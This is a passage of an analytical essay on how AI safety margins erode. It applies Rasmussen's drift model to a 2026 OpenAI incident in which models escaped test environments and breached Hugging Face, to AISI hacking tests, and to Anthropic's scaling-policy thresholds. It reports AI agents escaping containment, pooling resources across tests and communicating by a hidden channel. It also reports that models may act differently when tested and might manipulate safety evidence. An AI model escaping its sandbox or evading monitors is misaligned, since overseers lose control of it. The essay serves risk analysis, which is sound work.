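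The rule could still weaken in the way Rasmussen described. If severe alerts are frequent and most are harmless, responders will learn to dismiss them within the half hour, and managers may be tempted to label fewer alerts as severe. Both changes would save effort and might have no visible effect for years. OpenAI could watch for them by recording how many alerts it labels as severe, how quickly staff dismiss them, and how many dismissals a separate team later finds were wrong.

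### The incident and the model's predictions

Vicente and colleagues drew seven predictions from Rasmussen's model, and the one about levels that fail to inform one another fits this case best. One team saw the channel in May, responders connected it to a test in June, and the leaders who handled the July compromise knew of neither finding. The prediction about missing feedback fits in part. The monitors that might have provided it were not running, but other feedback existed and did not reach the right people, as at Walkerton.

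The incident also had several causes at several levels, as most large accidents do. There is good evidence at the levels inside OpenAI that safety depends on the whole system, but very little at the levels above the company, because government's role in the map is inferred.

These facts match structural secrecy better than the normalization of deviance. People grow used to a departure from the rules only after encountering it repeatedly. The leaders of the July response had not grown used to the agents' channel, because nobody had told them about it. The on-call staff in June may have regarded such behaviour as normal, but one decision is not enough to show a habit. OpenAI was also willing to stop work in other cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had paused another unreleased model after it escaped its test environment.

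This record is not enough to test the two predictions about drift, because OpenAI has not published its earlier practices. If someone removed monitors from hacking tests to save money or effort, that would be drift. But the monitors may never have run on those tests, in which case the gap was an old one at a company that said it was investing heavily in monitoring. An investigator would also need to know how on-call staff handled similar alerts a year earlier.

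The model's remaining prediction is that defences erode gradually until an ordinary event triggers an accident. Restarting a routine test was certainly an ordinary event. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months beforehand, so containment had also been failing for some time. But the known failures came from agents finding holes in the safeguards, and it is unclear whether staff had also let the safeguards lapse. OpenAI's description of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is closer to Perrow's theory that accidents happen when small failures combine in unforeseeable ways. The warnings in May and June count against explaining the breach by that theory alone, because staff saw part of the problem weeks before the attack.

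The claim that commercial pressure contributed is also an inference. A company in a hurry might resume tests two days after discovering an administrator-level compromise, but so might staff who believed they had fixed the fault. The research model had no launch date to meet, which weakens the case that a deadline alone explains the restart, although OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The test schedules and the messages sent before the restart could show whether anyone objected to a delay and why.

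OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* (2026). If he is right, the safeguards may have been as strong in July as when OpenAI validated them, but no longer strong enough for the models they were meant to contain. This explanation doesn't require OpenAI to have rushed or neglected the safeguards.

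## How rising AI capability moves the boundary of safe operation

A safeguard can become inadequate without anyone weakening it if models grow too capable for it, as may have happened at OpenAI in July 2026. In Rasmussen's diagram, practice moves toward a fixed boundary of safe operation, so the diagram doesn't show this kind of change.

It is reasonable to assume a fixed boundary for a ferry, because the amount of water that will capsize a particular ship does not change from year to year. A crew that changes nothing therefore keeps its safety margin. The diagram leaves out two effects that Rasmussen recognised. He knew that a boundary could move, for example when other people let their defences lapse, and his map of conflicts in shipping describes captains' learning by doing as inadequate when technology changes fast.

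In AI, the hazardous process becomes more powerful with each model. A test environment that holds one model may not hold the next, because the next may find a hole that the first one missed. The boundary of safe operation then moves toward the company, which loses margin even if it keeps every safeguard unchanged. A written policy can hide this loss. Suppose the policy sets a limit 4 units inside the real boundary, and the boundary moves 1 unit closer each month. After four months the two coincide, and from then on staff can follow the policy and still cause an accident.

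One can describe training a stronger model as moving the boundary or as moving the company toward it. The margin is the same size either way, but the distinction matters because different people control drift and the boundary's motion. Drift comes from many small decisions that nobody adds up, whereas executives deliberately decide to train a stronger model. Some of the boundary's motion also comes from outside the company. A developer that stopped training tomorrow would still have to defend itself against attackers who use other developers' newer models.

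### The safety margin as a rate

The two motions add up, so a company's margin shrinks each month by:

*pressure − counter-gradient + advance of the boundary*

Here "pressure" means the combined effect of the cost and effort gradients. Dividing the margin by the amount lost each month gives the number of months the margin will last.

Suppose a company has a margin of 10 units and faces a net pressure of 0.2 units a month after subtracting the counter-gradient. The units are illustrative, because nobody can measure an AI developer's margin on such a scale. If the boundary stays still, the margin lasts 50 months. If the boundary advances by 1 unit a month, the company loses 1.2 units a month and the margin lasts about 8 months. If the boundary advances by 2 units a month, the margin lasts about 4.5 months.

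If the company also improves its safeguards by 0.5 units a month, practice moves away from danger by a net 0.3 units a month. But the boundary advances by 1 unit a month, so the margin still shrinks by 0.7. After a year, an auditor who compared the safeguards with last year's would correctly report progress, even though the margin had fallen from 10 units to 1.6.

| Advance of the boundary per month | Margin lasts, with no improvement | Margin lasts, with safeguards improving by 0.5 a month |
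|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 months | Margin grows |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 14.3 months |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |

This company would have to improve its safeguards by 1.2 units a month to hold its margin steady against an advance of 1 unit. Otherwise it would have to slow the advance itself, as proposals to pace AI development aim to do.

If AI capability moves the boundary much faster than staff cut corners, drift is no longer the main problem, and a company could follow all of Rasmussen's advice about it and gain very little time. In the example, a company that eliminated the net pressure of 0.2 would keep its margin forever if the boundary stayed still. But if the boundary advanced by 1 unit a month, its margin would last only 10 months instead of 8.3.

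Some company promises guard against drift toward the boundary but not against movement of the boundary itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against people using its models to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent drift, but protections that only stayed the same would fall behind as the boundary moved. Anthropic also expects to remain able to argue convincingly that its models do not make catastrophes from these weapons significantly more likely, which would require stronger protections as the models improve, though it says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

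### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

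Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the yearly gain. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, a developer's better algorithms and extra computing power together used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year. At double the rate, the yearly increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

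If the boundary moves in step with these capabilities, a doubling corresponds to the boundary in the invented example moving 2 units a month instead of 1, so the margin lasts 4.5 months instead of 8.3. With the figures at the two ends of METR's range, it lasts 6.7 months or 3.1. All of these are much shorter than the 50 months the company would have if the boundary stayed still.

METR's main measurement was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

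The acceleration is clearest in models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. He finds that reading untenable once he includes recent internal models, which also raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If he is right, the boundary is moving faster for the company's staff than a regulator would infer from public releases.

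*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Assuming a constant advance may therefore be too optimistic. If the boundary's advance started at 1 unit a month and grew by 10 per cent each month, the margin in the example would last about six and a half months instead of eight.

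Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measured tasks also have clear answers, and progress on them doesn't necessarily move the boundary equally for every hazard. For example, a model could become much better at mathematics without becoming much better at escaping a test environment.

A boundary can be moving quickly and still be some distance away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

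### Successive models against the same defences

Researchers can measure the second motion more directly in tests on simulated computer networks, because they can keep the defences fixed and change the attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

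AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest of these networks, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run. Drift cannot explain this result, because nobody had neglected the defences that stopped the earlier model.

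*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". The cyber security centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, no defenders were working on the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. An ordinary customer using a released model would face more obstacles. But a developer measuring a new model's full ability also switches off some safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, so the result is a fair warning about how strong the containment for internal tests must be.

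Researchers also estimate growth by timing how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the first rate gives almost a threefold increase and the second almost sixfold. The later estimate requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time within a fixed computing budget, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a separate group that used a similar method with ten security professionals, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

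Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Progress may instead come in jumps. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the length of tasks Anthropic's best model could complete half the time grew from about 12 hours of human work to 87 in the two months before the company announced Mythos Preview. The post converts an index score into hours, so this is an extrapolation rather than a measurement.

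A shrinking margin is harder to notice when the boundary moves in jumps. Suppose the boundary advances by an average of 1 unit a month, but in steps of 6 units every six months, when a new model arrives. The company with 10 units of margin and a net pressure of 0.2 units a month has 1.6 units left just before the second new model. That would last another eight months at the slow rate its staff have seen between models, but the new model uses it all up at once.

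### Capability gained after training

These gains come from giving models more computing power as well as from newer models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another of the institute's studies, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 while varying how much computing power each could use during the test. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

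*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of the institute's results, reports how many steps of a simulated 32-step attack AI models completed. The best model in February 2026 completed 9.8 steps on average, up from fewer than 2 for the best model 18 months earlier. With more time and computing power, the same February model completed 15.6. On this one test, paying for a longer run therefore added nearly 6 steps, roughly as much as a year of progress in new models.

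A developer knows when it has trained a new model and can test it before anyone uses it. Gains from longer runs, or from software that helps a model take notes and divide up work, can come after the developer has approved the model, even without anyone deciding to make them. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident pooled their work and computing power across separate tests and could do far more together than any one of them could alone. A test of one agent with a small budget would have understated what the group could do.

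Wider access moves the boundary for people outside the leading companies. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months earlier. Users can sometimes strip the safeguards from open-weight models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). A hospital that relied on a developer to refuse hackers' requests might therefore have about half a year before hackers could get a similar model without the refusals. Regulators need far longer than that to write a detailed rule.

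Giving a model more autonomy can make it more dangerous even if its test scores do not rise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* warns that misaligned behaviour in more capable and autonomous systems can lead to consequential actions in the real world. Someone who reads a model's suggestions before acting on them can stop a bad one, but if the model can change the company's code directly, the same suggestion may take effect before anyone sees it. Approving every action is tedious, so the effort gradient encourages staff to grant more autonomy, and this drift itself brings the boundary closer.

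### Whether safeguards can keep up

More capable models are also more useful as safeguards, since they can read logs that no person has time to read, test a company's defences by attacking them, and fix software flaws. If each new model strengthened safeguards as much as it increased the hazard, the safety margin would shrink only through the drift Rasmussen describes.

OpenAI is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning and wants safeguards that work at the speed of the agents. It also says it will pace capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. These plans are reasonable, but neither company has shown how fast the resulting protection will grow.

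In an experiment by METR, one model carried out a task while another checked its actions for signs that it was also pursuing a different task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This suggests that improvements in the monitored model may partly cancel out improvements in the monitor. A developer's newest model is especially hard to monitor, because the available monitors are either weaker than it or copies that may share its faults.

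Attackers and defenders can use the same AI to search for software flaws, but an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a repair and get everyone to install it. Defenders do have the advantage of choosing how to arrange their network. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* adds that they keep this advantage only if they maintain strong basic security and use AI themselves. The institute's hardest network had strong basic security but no AI defending it, so its defeat does not show whether defenders who meet both conditions would keep their advantage. A fairer test would have the same model attack and defend. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance in July 2026 to build open-source defensive tools, and results from such tools would be useful evidence.

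Testing appears to be falling behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models increasingly score so near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks that further improvement barely registers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the institute's hardest network, and that the models solved it on their first attempt. Weak testing affects the other safeguards too, since a company that cannot measure what a model can do does not know how strong its containment has to be.

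The hazard seems to be growing faster than the tests are improving, but there is too little evidence to tell whether monitoring and patching are keeping up. Much depends on how companies divide their resources, because AI that speeds up research will speed up whichever research a company assigns to it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

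## Making the boundary of unacceptable risk visible to developers

Rasmussen's preferred remedy for drift was to show people where the boundary of safe operation lies. How people can find that boundary depends largely on how often accidents happen, and Rasmussen sorted hazards into three classes partly by accident frequency.

### Small accidents, larger accidents and rare disasters

Workplace injuries are frequent enough that a construction company can compare this year's count with last year's and see whether its sites are becoming safer. Plane crashes, hotel fires and train collisions are too rare for that, so those industries investigate the latest accident and improve their designs. A nuclear meltdown is so destructive that designers can't rely on learning from one after it happens. They have to predict how it could unfold, and how likely it is, before the plant starts up.

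Rasmussen's chart of the three classes shows that how often a mature society accepts an accident is inversely proportional to the accident's size. A society that accepted an accident killing 10 people once a year would accept one killing 10,000 people only once in a thousand years, and nobody has records long enough to check a rate that low.

Engineers get around this by testing the parts separately. Suppose a developer wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous events gets past its safeguards. Testing the whole system would take about 30,000 events without a single failure. If the system consists of four independent safeguards, the developer can instead show that each one misses fewer than 1 event in 10. This takes 29 catches in a row for each safeguard, or 116 tests in total. In Rasmussen's description of nuclear safety analysis, operators can verify while the plant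 is running how often each defence fails, although they may never see all the defences fail together.

Severe AI risk belongs in the same class as nuclear meltdowns. Anthropic's safety framework covers catastrophes such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and nobody could rely on learning from one such catastrophe to prevent the next. Other AI hazards fit the other classes. A company can count fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI changed its incident response after the Hugging Face breach much as an airline would after a crash. Rasmussen expected most workplaces to need several strategies at once.

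The predictive models that rare disasters require are mostly missing for AI. Such models work best when the hazard is well defined and the design of the plant limits the course an accident can take, as a reactor's pipes and valves do. An AI agent can look for a route its designers never considered. AI safeguards also tend to share weaknesses, so developers can't use the shortcut that reduces 30,000 tests to 116. A developer may also replace a model before anyone has collected reliable failure rates for the safeguards around it.

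### Tools for locating the boundary

Without such models, developers and their critics rely on a mixture of other tools.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A judgement about which abilities would make a model dangerous | A line at which stronger safeguards become due |
| Dangerous-capability test | A model, a set of tasks, and the prompts, software and computing power needed to bring out its ability | A score |
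| Numerical limit on risk | A decision about how much risk is tolerable, and an estimate of the actual risk | A finding that the risk is above or below the limit |
| Written safety argument | Test results, descriptions of safeguards, and assumptions | A reasoned case that the risk is low enough |
| Near-miss reports | Staff accounts and logs of what almost went wrong | Weak points to repair, and a trend over time |

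The clarity of a capability threshold depends on its wording. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* set one threshold at models that could significantly help skilled teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* had lowered the required harm to roughly that of COVID-19, but the model now had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The first change makes the threshold easier to cross and the second makes it harder, so a model could cross the threshold in one version but not the other. A capability threshold also describes only what a model can do, while the risk depends on safeguards and who has access too.

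High scores on dangerous-capability tests are easier to interpret than low ones. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities to be low. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how they behave in use.

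Numerical limits are common in other hazardous industries, but using one requires an estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of four safeguards, one shared weakness raised the number of dangerous events that got through from 1 to 101 in every 10,000. If the law allowed 10 in 10,000, the developer would pass or fail depending on whether it assumed the safeguards shared a weakness, which its ordinary tests could hardly check. A limit would still be useful, because it would oblige the developer to publish an estimate and the assumptions behind it. Managers could then monitor those assumptions, as they can in a nuclear plant.

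Written safety arguments, often called safety cases, can combine evidence that no single test provides. Anthropic now relies on them heavily. Its recommendations for the industry ask developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but do not set a fixed list of controls. It concedes that people may disagree about what makes an argument good. Its own staff write the argument, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether it is adequate. Anthropic also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might manipulate the evidence.

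An outside reader can catch faulty reasoning in a company's report but will have trouble noticing what the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they call the exercise "relatively lightweight".

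Near-miss reports depend on staff noticing a problem and being willing to mention it. A falling count can mean that a company has become safer, or that people have stopped reporting problems they regard as normal, as happened at NASA. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and updates its board on the reports every quarter. The closest it has come to publishing a near-miss record is a short list of lapses from its first year under the policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.

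Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the deadline to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. But a company whose staff were drifting toward unsafe operation could also respond to every lapse by changing the rule to fit the practice. The quality of the later tests would show whether the extension had improved testing or only accommodated the drift.

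### The buffer of six times effective compute

Another lapse on the list concerned the safety margin. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined this margin in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even if the company buys no new chips. The policy required tests to provide a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level.

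The buffer allowed for progress between one round of tests and the next. If a model falls just short of the alarm and the company does not test again until effective compute has grown fourfold, the next model is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, the whole buffer is used up in about ten months, or about five at double that rate of progress.

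To set such an alarm, testers need to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic found that it could not predict this with confidence. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The policy it adopted that month replaced the fixed buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

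This was an honest reason, and a buffer that nobody can measure gives little protection, but removing it changed what staff had to prove. A team that could not establish the buffer had previously broken the policy and had to say so, whereas the new rule let it proceed on a rough estimate. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The signs of sudden jumps in capabilities in 2026 suggest that these predictions are now necessary.

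### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, because it was concerned that capabilities could advance faster than it could assess them. It has redefined the threshold several times since.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Upper level: a model that could dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
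| 24 February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 8 July 2026 | The same replacement test, or progress at double both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI |

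On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Reaching that level would have obliged the company to produce an affirmative case, a document showing how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the level and the obligation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing such a case, though its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had not stopped analysing the risk. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the threshold had not required one.

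The April change cleared up an ambiguity in the February wording, which readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities overall. The two can differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI's help, and AI brings it back to the former rate. Progress is then twice what Anthropic would expect without AI, which satisfies the April comparison. It does not satisfy the July version, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress could remain steady. The same update required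 that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where the earlier version required only that it "could". Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July definition suits the purpose Anthropic gave for it. But AI that provides half of a company's progress creates other dangers, such as errors or sabotage in research that few people check, whether or not total progress is accelerating. A threshold based on acceleration can miss these dangers.

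In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not.

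The difference between 1.97 and 2 makes almost no practical difference. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 a year, a factor of 1.97 multiplies it by 76 and a factor of 2 by 81. METR's later estimate for October had a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3, which would multiply effective compute by anywhere from 17 to 729. With that much uncertainty, people looking at the same evidence can in good faith place a company on either side of the line.

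Anthropic changed its public position within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

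A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Rasmussen's approach to rare disasters calls for acting on forecasts. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will decide late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to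 find it in a securities filing.

The determination commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, central logging of AI development, systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and reports on all of these with outside review, but it does not commit the company to a pause.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Reaching a threshold had heavier consequences under earlier versions of the policy. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the existing thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. A pledge that Anthropic has since abandoned implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

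Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe how this can backfire. If crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare the crossing, which can mislead the public about the risk. Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

The incentive can delay a declaration even when everyone is honest. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and a declaration would delay a release by a month, which could cost Anthropic up to about $2 billion in revenue on the earlier estimate. A manager can ask for more tests, prefer the stricter reading of an ambiguous definition, or propose a clearer definition that is harder to meet. Each of these can be reasonable, but each postpones the declaration. People then repeatedly conclude "not yet" from balanced evidence, and the boundary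 they perceive moves outward as the models advance. This resembles drift, except that the pressure affects where people place the boundary as well as how close to it they work.

Anthropic reduced the incentive to understate risk mainly by attaching fewer consequences to declaring it. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer reading, particularly because they think the new risk reports and public roadmap of safety goals help compensate for the changes. The loss also worried them less than it worried others because they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Keeping the commitment with that exception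 would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Later events are consistent with this account of the incentive. In February, Anthropic found that its model had not crossed, at a time when a crossing would have required an affirmative case. It declared a crossing in November, when that mainly required work it had already planned, including the listed security research projects, which it had launched by April. But its models had also become much more capable between the two decisions, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

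A pause would have shown the public that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund doubt that the public would react the same way to a less demanding declaration, in which the company admitted to unacceptable risk in a report but justified deployment anyway. They suggest adding relatively modest commitments, such as minimum staffing or spending for safety goals, and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

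Some checks already in the policy make it harder to hide a crossing. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. If its case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk its models add to that already posed by rivals' models, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted, an outside organisation must review it. However, a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold, so this review depends on the declaration that the company had a reason to avoid. The trust can partly compensate for this by requesting an outside review at any time.

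Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger lighter duties. If each step is only slightly more demanding than the one before, a manager gains little by postponing it, whereas a single, very demanding step gives everyone near it a reason to ignore signs that it is due. Outside bodies with the power to test models could also decide, instead of the company, whether a threshold has been reached.

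### Working close to a known boundary

Rasmussen thought that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin from an unknown one, because large margins tend to erode. Whether this is right depends on how well people can locate the boundary and how fast it moves.

Suppose company A works 2 units from where it believes the boundary is, and its estimate is accurate to within 1 unit. Its real margin is between 1 and 3 units. Company B keeps 10 units away but knows the boundary only to within 8, so its real margin is between 2 and 18. At first B is safer in both the best case and the worst. Now suppose, as in the situation Rasmussen had in mind, that B's staff drift toward the boundary by 0.2 units a month while A's staff can see it and hold their position. After ten months, B could be over the boundary, while A would still be safe.

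If the boundary also advances by 1 unit a month, A could cross it after one month and is certain to cross it within three, unless it keeps measuring and adjusting. B gets 1.2 units closer to the boundary each month and would cross it after somewhere between about 7 weeks and 15 months. A's strategy works only if it can locate the boundary again every few weeks, but experts spent five months building the UK institute's hardest cyber test.

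The case for AI developers working near the boundary is weak. Rasmussen's warning about large margins has more support, since Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted only 13 months, although Anthropic attributed this to the difficulty of measurement, not commercial pressure. A developer that wants a large margin will have to define it in terms staff can check, such as which systems a model can reach or how many people must approve an action.

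### More confidence than the science allows

Numbered levels and capability thresholds make a safety framework look like an engineering specification. Critics can fairly object that this implies more confidence than the science allows. An engineer who reads that a model is below a threshold may think its distance from danger is known, when the company has only judged that the evidence does not yet show that the model has crossed the threshold.

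The commitments could also look firmer than they were. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, concedes that it had been easy to think the company was irrevocably binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. In the current version, Anthropic more candidly admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

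Openness about uncertainty also has a drawback, since a vague threshold is easier to dispute than a sharp one. Williams and Freund still prefer honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep. A developer could be honest and still keep a sharp threshold by publishing a range beside it and acting when the upper end of the range crossed it. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a threshold of 2 would have triggered action without argument over whether the true figure was 1.97. The developer would sometimes act too early under this rule, but it would have a commercial reason to pay for better measurements, because a narrower range would let it proceed sooner.

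## How competitors' releases lower accepted safety standards

A developer that stops early at an uncertain threshold may soon see a rival release a similar model with weaker safeguards. If no visible harm follows, people start to take the release as evidence that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary. It becomes the standard for what is acceptable, and other companies relax their own requirements. Any of them could return to the stricter safeguards, but only that company would bear the disadvantage. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back on its own can fall behind competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

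This process resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that a developer takes reassurance from another company's record instead of its own. NASA's managers knew that their seals had eroded. A developer that sees a rival's uneventful release usually doesn't know how many near misses the rival had, so it has even less reason to move its perceived boundary of safe operation.

### Three companies and their weakest rival

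Suppose three companies have safety standards of 10, 8 and 6, where a higher number is stricter, and each has a rule that lets it drop to the level of its weakest rival. The companies at 10 and 8 both drop to 6. The third company can't use the rule, because neither rival's standard is lower than its own. If it later cuts its standard to 5 for another reason, such as a shortage of money or drift among its staff, the other two can follow. The average would then have fallen from 8 to 5, even though two of the three companies only matched a rival's standard.

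Nothing in the rule brings the standards back up. If the weakest company returned to 6, the others could stay at 5.

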